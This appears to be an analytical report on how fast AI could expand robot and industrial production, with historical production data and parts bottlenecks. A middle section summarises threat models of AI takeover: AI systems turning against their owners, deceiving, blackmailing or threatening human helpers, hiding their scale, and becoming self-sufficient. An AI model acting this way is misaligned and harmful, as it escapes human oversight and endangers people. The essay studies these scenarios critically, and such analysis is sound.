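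Davidson and Hadshar take fruit flies and rats as proof that complex self-copying machines can double in days or weeks, since these animals have brains and reproduce themselves from raw materials. Fruit flies take about a week to grow from egg to adult in warm conditions, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in days. Rats need about six weeks. But a fly eats food that other organisms have already made, and it copies only itself. A self-copying industry would have to start from ore and sunlight and also make chips, furnaces and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so they also give the figure for rats.

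Extending the experience curve gives much stranger results. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 percent of the solar energy reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as the human body. Makers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the estimate was made, so production could grow a billionfold, or about thirty doublings. Starting from one year, the doubling time falls to a few days in their conservative case, a few hours in their middle case and less than a second in their aggressive case. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so at least the aggressive case is wrong, and the method doesn't show after how many doublings the curve stops holding.

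Energy sets a more concrete limit. A solar panel today takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on new panels could not double much faster than that until panels took less energy to make, although existing power stations could supply some of the difference for a while. Some plants double their mass in days using sunlight, so much faster growth is physically possible, but nobody has designed a solar industry that could grow that fast. Doubling times of weeks are therefore guesses about technology that nobody has invented, unlike the estimates of one to three years, which are based on existing factories.

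### Could an AI that does remote work also run robots?

Everything above assumes robots that can do physical work without people. 80,000 Hours writes that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that such robots won't exist. Whether they will exist is probably the central disagreement between people who expect the gap to close within years and those who expect it to take decades.

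In the fifth part of his series on the industrial explosion, Binder argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could control physical machines. He defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all the work people can do remotely. People already drive cars, fly drones and perform surgery from a distance, so AGI could do the same if it had suitable machines. Remote work also requires many of the skills needed for physical control, such as predicting how objects move, reacting in real time and learning on the job. A person can usually manage an unfamiliar machine within hours and run it well within months, and Binder expects AGI to learn at least as fast.

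Binder then estimates how much of the work is manual. Using O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, he sorted the tasks in the heavy industries that an economy would need to copy itself. More than half were either unnecessary without human workers or could be done at a computer. Operating vehicles and machines made up 6 percent, and reading instruments or inspecting parts another 8 percent. The remaining 33 percent needed movement and manual skill. Half of this manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. About a third is outdoor work such as construction. The rest, about 6 percent of all the labor, is installation, maintenance and repair, which he considers the hardest to automate.

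Binder's evidence that robots can physically do this work comes largely from robots controlled by people. If a robot can fold laundry while a person steers it, its body is capable of the task even if its software is not. In one newspaper demonstration, a remote operator used 1X's humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher and fetch a bottle from a fridge. These demonstrations were slow, and Binder notes that he saw no heavy or forceful work and that choreographed videos show little about reliability.

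Software has also improved. Companies such as Physical Intelligence, Google and Figure now combine a large model for planning with a faster one for controlling the robot's movements. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household-style manipulation challenges that he considered beyond existing systems. Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder set, which no one had completed when Binder wrote.

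Demonstrations are a poor guide to what a factory needs. A robot that performs one operation a minute fails about every 100 minutes if it succeeds 99 percent of the time, and about every 17 hours if it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Binder argues that 99.9 percent is good enough if the AI can recognize a failure and fix it, which a preprogrammed arm cannot do. If he is right, general intelligence would reduce the need for near-perfect movement. The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a plant that runs for months without workers. Humanoids in commercial use still often need remote operators.

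The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more doubtful. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that today's humanoids are trained without any attempt to reproduce the hand's roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Binder replies that people with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass, and that people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld. Machines can also hold tools directly, without a hand. Binder's examples are good evidence that intelligence can make up for crude hands, but the people in them work more slowly or clumsily. A robot that took twice as long over each task would lengthen the payback time, so clumsy hands could slow the industrial loop without stopping it.

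A separate objection is that training data for robots is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of how it feels to tighten a bolt. Companies collect such data mainly by having people steer robots through tasks repeatedly. Simulators could produce far more, but they still reproduce the physics of contact poorly for many kinds of manipulation. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a billion hours of recorded work were enough, paying operators $30 an hour would cost $30 billion, about 3 percent of this year's spending on AI chips and data centers.

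Finding the robots would be harder. Recording a billion hours in a year would take 250,000 robots working two shifts a day. Makers will have shipped fewer than 100,000 humanoids in 2025 and 2026 combined, by Counterpoint Research's count and forecast. Data could also come from industrial arms and from people wearing cameras and sensors while they work. Nobody knows whether a billion hours is more than needed or far too few. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need much less, since a twenty-year-old has been awake for only about 120,000 hours.

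Binder's definition of AGI assumes that kind of learning. A system that could master every kind of remote work, including steering machines it had never seen, could almost by definition run robots. But AI may develop unevenly. 80,000 Hours describes a path on which systems become especially good at coding and AI research while daily life looks much the same. Such a system could greatly increase the cognitive labor available to its owner and still be poor at controlling a robot arm. It could help by writing better simulators and designing better robots, but the industrial loop would begin only after a delay, and Binder's argument includes no estimate of its length.

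Binder guesses that a few percent of the tasks would be beyond today's hardware even with AGI in control, mainly routing loose cables and working by feel where a camera cannot see. He thinks engineers could redesign equipment to avoid much of this work, and people could do the rest. He expects the engineering to happen during a build-out that would take several years anyway, so he thinks the lack of capable designs would add little to the delay caused by the shortage of machines.

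## The view that an AI would need few machines of its own

The growth rate of robots matters less if people do the physical work. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, roughly a thousand for every industrial robot, and many of them already get instructions through a phone or computer. Some writers argue that an AI able to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people would have plenty of workers from its first day, even if the number of robots grew slowly.

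How easily an AI could get human help depends on whether it is working for its owners or against them. A government or company that owns a leading system already employs people and can tell its managers to follow the system's plans. An AI acting against its owners would have to find helpers who did not know or care whom they were working for. Most writing on this view concerns the second, harder case.

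### Human helpers first, robots later

The clearest statement of this view is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems turn against people and cooperate with each other, and asks whether they could win.

Karnofsky thinks they could win without being cleverer than people, because there would be so many of them. His example is a system that can do anything a person can do remotely, takes 10^30 calculations to train and needs 10^14 calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then supply

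10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years

Its developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. The inputs are rough guesses for an AI arriving around 2036, though he notes that the central estimates in the study he used would give a larger number.

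Human allies would then rent property and servers for the AI systems, so that the operation looked like an ordinary business to the authorities. Karnofsky expects the systems to win allies by deception and threats, but also by honest promises of good treatment later. In most of his scenarios, the protected site would then build factories, robots and military equipment until it could defeat everyone else. He also expects companies and armies to have put AI in charge of many vehicles, robots and drones by then. The routes he describes that need few machines are disabling other people's equipment through computer networks and inventing powerful new weapons. His essay, which he calls speculative, makes a better case that an AI could start with few machines than that it could defeat everyone else with few.

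Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further, saying in the online supplement to their 2025 book that a superintelligence might not need robots at all, only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory (If Anyone Builds It, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*). That claim depends on scientific abilities that no system has yet shown, and the supplement doesn't estimate how long the work would take. In the book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an AI first acts through people it pays or blackmails and later controls machinery and robots directly.

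Yudkowsky and Soares offer precedents for AI getting help from people. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to recruit them. Hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that a language model had invented. Truth Terminal, an X account run by a language model, asked for money to rent a server, and by 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, according to AI Frontiers.

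These cases show that people will give time or money when prompted by software, and sometimes unprompted. No one in them did skilled or dangerous work for months on an AI's orders. The crime bosses are the closest match, but most had built their organizations in person before going to prison and had people outside who could punish disobedience.

### A tenfold rise in output from workers directed by AI

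In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much more people could produce under AI direction. They describe this as the first stage of the industrial explosion, before factories can run without people. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would watch the work and advise each person in real time. The systems could also use this data to improve how whole factories run and to adjust the plans of complicated projects as they progress. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because it requires better thinking but no new robots.

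They multiply three gains, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and round the result to about 10.

| Source of the gain | Rise in output | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | American laborers earn $13 to $26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | None |

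None of this evidence comes from a trial in which AI directed a factory. The wage range also supports less than a doubling, because the top wage is twice the bottom one but only a third above the middle, and wages vary with location and experience as well as productivity. The studies within firms are better evidence, and their highest estimate is a factor of 2. Davidson and Hadshar round up because AI might make workers more productive than today's best. The true gain could be larger in jobs where one good decision saves a month of work, since researchers mostly measure output where it is easy to count. It could also be larger in poor countries, unless unreliable power and weak institutions hold their factories back more than a lack of skill does.

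The factor of 3 for better-run firms overlaps with the factor of 2 for better workers, because top firms tend to hire top workers. Multiplying these factors therefore counts some of the gain twice.

Davidson and Hadshar think the manual workforce could easily double, because AI would leave office workers without work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that work people can do remotely earns about half of all American wages. If so, and if it pays better than manual work, then fewer than half of workers do it. But moving all of them to manual jobs would not quite double the manual workforce, and many would be too old or unwilling to switch.

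The multiplication also leaves out machines and materials. Suppose that better and more numerous workers together supply four times as much labor, and the stock of machines stays the same. If labor accounts for two thirds of costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output becomes

1 / (0.667/4 + 0.333) = 2.0

So output doubles instead of quadrupling, and the total gain, including better management, is sixfold instead of twelvefold. Night shifts would get more out of machines that now stand idle, but blast furnaces and chip factories already run around the clock. Making ten times as many of the same goods would also take nearly ten times as much steel and cement. An economy could avoid some of that extra steel and cement by switching to products worth more per ton, such as robots.

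If each of the three factors were only 1.5, output would still rise 3.4-fold. If output grew in proportion to the number of machines, and that number grew 9 percent a year, machines alone would take 14 years to raise output that much and 27 years to raise it tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar think employers could in principle start using AI to direct workers quite quickly, though the speed would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted. They treat the gain as one-time because people can only work so efficiently. After that, further growth would need robots.

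### Hiring and persuading people

AI agents already pay people to do small physical jobs. In February 2026, RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people, had more than 11,000 job ads, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. One ad offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent that helped run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. By the middle of that month, more than 518,000 people had signed up, according to a WIRED count cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. That is about 47 people per ad, though people who sign up don't have to take a job.

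The jobs were still small in July, such as checking whether a shop exists at its stated address or watering a tree, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). JURIST adds that an agent usually works for a company or developer that connected it to the site. The site is therefore good evidence that people will work for software that pays them, but it provides little evidence about an AI that hires people for its own purposes.

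The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

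Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and had prepared for about eight hours, moved agreement by 8.3 points. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the researchers let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, its lead narrowed to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

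In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group that had chatted about a neutral topic. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years got about 7 pence more.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their chats. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders detectably affected a new donation decision. AI still changed opinions more than people did, but an AI that relied on persuasion would have to keep talking to its helpers. That might be easy, since it could talk to all of them every day, but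 the researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Participants gave up nothing by changing their opinion on a policy, and at most £1 by donating. Workers directed by an AI might have to accept danger, break the law or keep working after learning what the work was for. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and could leave after two exchanges. Their partners were also strangers, while workers can ask colleagues and friends what they think.

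The AI's lead also came from writing a lot very quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and a conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. Speaking 294 words takes about two minutes, so an AI that gave orders through an earpiece might have less of an advantage over a human supervisor.

The study gives more support to the idea that an AI could deceive people. How much participants suspected their partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A helper who saw only one small part of a project would have even less chance of spotting a lie about the project's purpose.

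### When people refuse

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee consider a society under AI control in their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* The AI would make the decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces would do as it told them. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do. But he doubts that the people would put up with it.

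People have worked against their will under occupying armies and in forced labor camps, so workers would not necessarily refuse to work for an AI. But armed guards were present in those cases. An AI without machines of its own would need people to act as guards and would have to keep them loyal. Online threats may be enough to control a few officials or executives with secrets to hide, but they are much less likely to keep millions of workers at their jobs once those workers know that many others have been threatened too.

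A plan that needs 50 human helpers can stay secret, but one that needs a million probably cannot, unless the work looks like ordinary employment. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, because revolts often turn into open fighting very quickly. The AI systems might also hide how large they had become, appearing to be a small, troublesome group that is dangerous to attack.

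Another of his answers to the objection that people could switch off the servers is that, if AI systems everywhere cooperated, people who tried to fight back would get no help from their own AI systems. This assumes cooperation, but systems from competing companies may have different goals, and some may be loyal to their owners.

### Gaining an advantage and keeping it without people

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that an AI could dominate its rivals while people still ran its power stations. She proposes a stricter milestone, the self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch new chips, build new power stations, and find new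 materials when old sources ran out.

Cotra notes that an AI that killed everyone before it could do without people would soon shut down too. But she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If she is right, the size of the robot stock is a much better guide to when an AI could do without people than to when it could gain an advantage.

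Workers who can switch off the power have leverage over an AI that depends on it. Power stations need staff every day, whereas installed chips would keep working for years after the last chip factory closed. An AI might therefore tolerate a strike at a chip factory but not at its power stations, which it would probably try to automate first.

A shortage of machines could also delay the advantage itself. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects superintelligent systems to be held back by their inability to act directly on the physical world. He thinks they would respond by pouring resources into robots and converting car factories to make them. An AI would have less reason to do this if human helpers could do everything it wanted well enough.

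It is uncertain how many people an AI would still need, but Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. Replacing 20 million people one for one with humanoid robots would take 39 years at the 510,000 robots a year that IDC forecasts for 2030, or 13 years if each robot worked three shifts and never wore out. Production could grow far beyond that forecast, and specialized machines could do many of the jobs. Even so, the calculation shows why the number of machines strongly limits self-sufficiency.

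Cotra thinks the risk of a takeover changes once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that low for a long time. A machine might do 99 percent of a job, but a person would still have to do the rest on site, and the jobs are scattered over mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world.

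Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know how to deal with particular faults in particular machines. Cotra replies that AI companies have a strong financial reason to train systems on this knowledge, and that sufficiently general systems could relearn it by experiment.

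Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, with a median estimate of about fifty years. They differ over how soon robots will be reliable and cheap to repair, and over whether AI could avoid the need for conventional robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that a capable enough AI would probably find a way to do something like this, but thinks the technology could take decades.

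## What past production ramp-ups and component supply say about robot growth

Any government, company or AI system that wanted far more robots would have to start with factories that people run. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how fast such factories could raise output if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The report assumes that money is no constraint and that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. It leaves out help from superintelligent AI and from robots that build robots.

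### Epoch AI's estimates for five kinds of robot

Denain and Rivière start from reference classes, or comparable past cases. They measure how fast robot output is growing now and how much demand shocks (sudden jumps in demand) sped up other industries in the past. They then check the result against how long factories take to build and how many robots the world's parts suppliers could support. Their main scenario has a demand shock at the end of 2027.

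| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no figure given |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from past shocks alone |
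| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid trend, because buyers already use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90 percent less than Boston Dynamics charges. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

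If current trends continue to 2031 without a shock, the report projects 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These projections probably count every machine made up to then, because at the doubling times in the table, makers would produce only about 73 million drones and 108 million wheeled robots in 2031. If so, the totals include many drones that would have crashed and many robot vacuum cleaners that would have been thrown away.

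### How much demand shocks have sped up output

Denain and Rivière compare the yearly growth factor of output before and after each past shock. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Case | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
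| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the normal range and multiply each robot's present annual growth factor by it. Quadruped output now grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, so a shock would raise this to between 3.2 and 5.1, doubling output every five to seven months. For mature types, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. Arms would be slower at the low end of the range, because their output grows by a factor of only about 1.09 a year, and multiplying this by 1.4 gives a doubling time of 20 months.

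The range leaves out the two extreme cases, synthetic rubber and drones. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with huge government funding. The drone figure of 1.32 times a year is too low for Ukraine, where the report describes workshops with no factories raising output to more than 2 million a year, or for Russia, whose forces reported a tenfold rise in deliveries in 2024. The figure probably covers all drones, including civilian ones.

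Multiplying an industry's existing growth by a speedup factor is also questionable when that growth is already fast. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output is growing about 2.5-fold a year when the shock arrives. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold a year, faster than any case in the table. Their calculation from past shocks alone gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but they settle on lower numbers after looking at factories and parts.

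### American aircraft, 1940 to 1944

The best-documented ramp-up is American military aircraft production. The yearly counts below come from the Army Air Forces' statistical tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*, and the figures for combat planes and airframe weight from *The Production Record*, a chapter of their official history.

| Year | All military aircraft | Growth | Combat planes | Growth | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth |
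|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 2,986 | | 24.6 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 times | 9,258 | 3.1 times | 90.5 | 3.7 times |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 times | 24,864 | 2.7 times | 314.8 | 3.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 times | 54,077 | 2.2 times | 758.8 | 2.4 times |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 times | 74,135 | 1.4 times | 1,101.1 | 1.5 times |

People who argue for a fast robot build-out often cite this case. One reader replying to an essay on robots by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recalled that combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled every year. The official figures support the tenfold rise if the period is two years. From 1940 to 1942, output of combat planes rose 8.3-fold by number, and output of all types rose 12.8-fold by airframe weight. Monthly output of all military aircraft was 255 in January 1940 and first passed ten times that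 level in January 1942. The yearly doubling lasted only through 1943.

Denain and Rivière's growth factor of 2.8 for fighters also seems slightly high. Fighter output grew by factors of 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6 in the four years after 1940, although a period starting in 1939 might give a higher average. Replacing 2.8 with 2.4 would lower the speedup from 2.2 to 1.9.

Heavy bombers are a closer match for humanoids because their production also started from almost nothing. The military accepted 61 in 1940 and 16,045 in 1944, a 263-fold rise, and the largest increase in a single year was eightfold. The same rise from 16,000 humanoids a year would bring production to 4.2 million a year, which is between the cautious and optimistic ends of Denain and Rivière's estimate.

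Most of the growth in aircraft output came from adding workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), the industry had no more than 100,000 workers in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. *The Production Record* gives more credit to new production methods, but its own figures show a larger contribution from hiring. Airframe weight rose 45-fold from 1940 to 1944 while the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold, so output per worker rose only about 2.8 times. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because the companies could not have used so many unskilled workers without assembly lines.

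Shortages slowed the aircraft industry's expansion. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942, aluminum until the summer of 1943, and experienced managers throughout. One study cited in the history ranks the shortage of managers among the main limits on the speed of the expansion. The five largest airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. AI systems that could manage and engineer would help most with the shortage of managers, and less with a shortage of machine tools.

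*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the preceding chapter of the same history, attributes the success of the aircraft program largely to factories and equipment that the country added in 1940 and 1941, before or just as it entered the war. Output peaked at 9,086 aircraft in March 1944, then declined because the armed services cut their orders.

### Smartphones, electric cars, solar panels and drones

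Wars are unusual because governments can order whole industries to change what they make. Consumer products show how quickly sales can grow through ordinary demand. Gartner, a market research firm, counted about 170 million smartphones sold in 2009 and 970 million in 2013. Electric car sales, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 10 million in 2022, according to the International Energy Agency. Annual solar installations rose from about 240 gigawatts in 2022 to 600 in 2024.

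| Product | Fast phase | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 1940–1943 | 2.4 times | 9 months |
| Electric cars | 2020–2022 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| Solar panels | 2022–2024 | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Smartphones | 2009–2013 | 1.5 times | 19 months |

Limited demand ended or slowed rapid growth in each of these cases. Smartphone sales leveled off at around 1.5 billion a year once most people who could afford a smartphone had bought one. Electric car sales grew only about 25 percent in 2024, after several governments cut subsidies. Solar panel makers can already produce far more panels than buyers install, and crowded power grids now limit sales.

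Robots that could replace manual workers would probably not run out of buyers for many years, so their fast-growth phase could last longer than the four years of the smartphone boom. Growth also depends on the starting point. Smartphones and electric cars were already selling in the millions when their fast-growth phases began, and their makers had suppliers for nearly every part.

Drones have scaled faster than any of these products. They need few special factories, and a workshop can start making them from imported motors and circuit boards. The drone boom is still under way and nobody knows what will end it, but Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to become the main limit eventually. They think a billion drones a year by the end of 2030 would be hard to reach because propeller output would have to grow so much in three years.

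### New factories and converted ones

Tesla went from groundbreaking to trial production at its Shanghai car factory in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a factory in China can be built in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is normal there. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant is quicker, and they cite Ford's Louisville plant, which switched from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Either way, output cannot rise far above its old trend until the new lines start.

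One estimate of the floor space needed to build humanoids is based on RoboFab, a US factory where Agility Robotics makes them. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. At 60 percent of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 very large factories, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

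These numbers are based on a production target. RoboFab now makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, at best about a thirteenth of the assumed density. At its planned staffing of 500 people in 70,000 square feet, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers, several times the top of Denain and Rivière's range. They reasonably expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 workers would be well under half the number American aircraft companies employed in 1943, so a lack of workers is unlikely to stop a country determined to build robots.

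The early stages of a production ramp-up can be uneven. The American company Figure reports that its factory went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At that rate, a plant working around the clock would make 8,760 a year. But Figure had built only a little over 350 of the model, about fifteen days' output at the new rate, so it had either just reached that rate or was not running the line all day.

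Tesla is converting part of its Fremont car plant to make its Optimus humanoid. In July 2026 it was still installing the first production lines and said only that production would start soon, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warned analysts that the robot would be harder to mass-produce than anything the company had built before. Tesla has more experience building factories quickly than almost any other Western company, so its slow start is more informative than a delay at a small firm would be.

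### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

The best-known estimate of what conversion could achieve comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025). He compares the two industries by weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg / 80 kg per robot = 1.7 billion robots a year

He halves this to account for conversion losses and rounds the result to about 1 billion robots a year, perhaps reached in under five years. He thinks buyers would want that many. If each doubling of output cuts costs by 20 percent, as it has for solar panels, a thousandfold increase in output would lower the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000.

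Todd also gives a slower case in which car factories cannot switch to making robots. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 1 billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles annually. At 30 percent annual growth, which he says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. One estimate in Cotra and Lee's debate is near the shorter figure, at 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

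The five-year version requires output to rise tenfold every year for five years. American heavy bomber production grew an average of fourfold a year over four years. Robot production could grow faster because it would need a much smaller share of the economy. Aircraft production cost about $17 billion in 1944, roughly 7 percent of American output, while ten million humanoids at $50,000 each would cost less than half a percent of world output. But a billion robots at $10,000 each would cost about $10 trillion, or more than 8 percent of world output, which is comparable to the share the United States spent on aircraft in 1944.

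Weight is a poor measure of how hard a machine is to make, because much of a car's weight is sheet steel and castings, while much of a humanoid's is motors and precision gears. A commenter on Todd's post argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because each large car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers. The commenter compared humanoids with surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which workers still largely build by hand, and expected the move to mass production to take 20 years. That comparison is probably too pessimistic, since warehouse robots don't need surgical precision and manufacturers already sell simple quadrupeds for the price of a laptop.

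Second World War production is better evidence about conversion than either argument. Ford set up an assembly line for B-24 bombers at Willow Run, Michigan, and had more trouble than it expected adapting car manufacturing methods to airframes. The plant delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. It took about three years to reach the highest annual output of any American plant, measured by airframe weight.

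Car companies contributed more by making engines than by assembling planes. Buick, Chevrolet, Ford, Packard, Studebaker, Dodge and Nash-Kelvinator built about 346,000 of the 802,000 aircraft engines the United States produced, or 43 percent. Ford and the aircraft division of General Motors assembled only about 7 percent of the planes. If the same pattern held for robots, the car industry would help most by making gears and motors, the parts most likely to run short.

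### Which parts are scarce

Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each part by the number that one robot of a given type needs. This gives an upper limit on output of that type of robot if it used every unit of the part.

| Part | World output supports this many humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gears (heavy joints such as the thigh) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gears (joints such as the elbow) | 500,000 |
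| Strain wave gears (wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The gears at the top of the table are reducers, which trade an electric motor's speed for turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Makers produce about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave reducers a year in the high-precision grades that robots need. The reference humanoid has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so each of these two types limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number built in 2025.

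The limit on humanoid output is lower because industrial arms need reducers too. If an arm uses three cycloidal reducers on average, the 570,000 arms made in 2025 took about 1.7 million of the 2 million available. The rest would supply only about 75,000 humanoids, not far above the 50,000 that Counterpoint Research expects makers to ship this year. Suppliers must therefore expand now for humanoid output to keep growing, and they have started to.

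More skillful hands would make the shortage worse. The reference robot has simple hands, while the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (small motor units) in each hand. If the industry moved toward such designs, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, mostly tiny ones that today's suppliers may not be equipped to make. Denain and Rivière think the robots that companies would buy first, for warehouses and light manufacturing, don't need such hands.

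Reducer production is easier to scale up than computer chip production. Makers work to tolerances of micrometers instead of nanometers and need no clean rooms, and Chinese companies are adding capacity while accepting low profits. Based on existing plans, Denain and Rivière expect capacity to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think it could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. American machine-tool makers and aluminum smelters took roughly two to three years to catch up with aircraft demand in the 1940s, so a three-year wait for the largest increases would fit that history.

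Individual firms are more confident about their own supply. According to The Robot Report, Figure claims its suppliers could support 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. That is 30 actuators per robot, in line with Denain and Rivière's range of 20 to 40 reducers per robot. But suppliers that could meet Figure's demand might not be able to meet the demand of all their customers at once.

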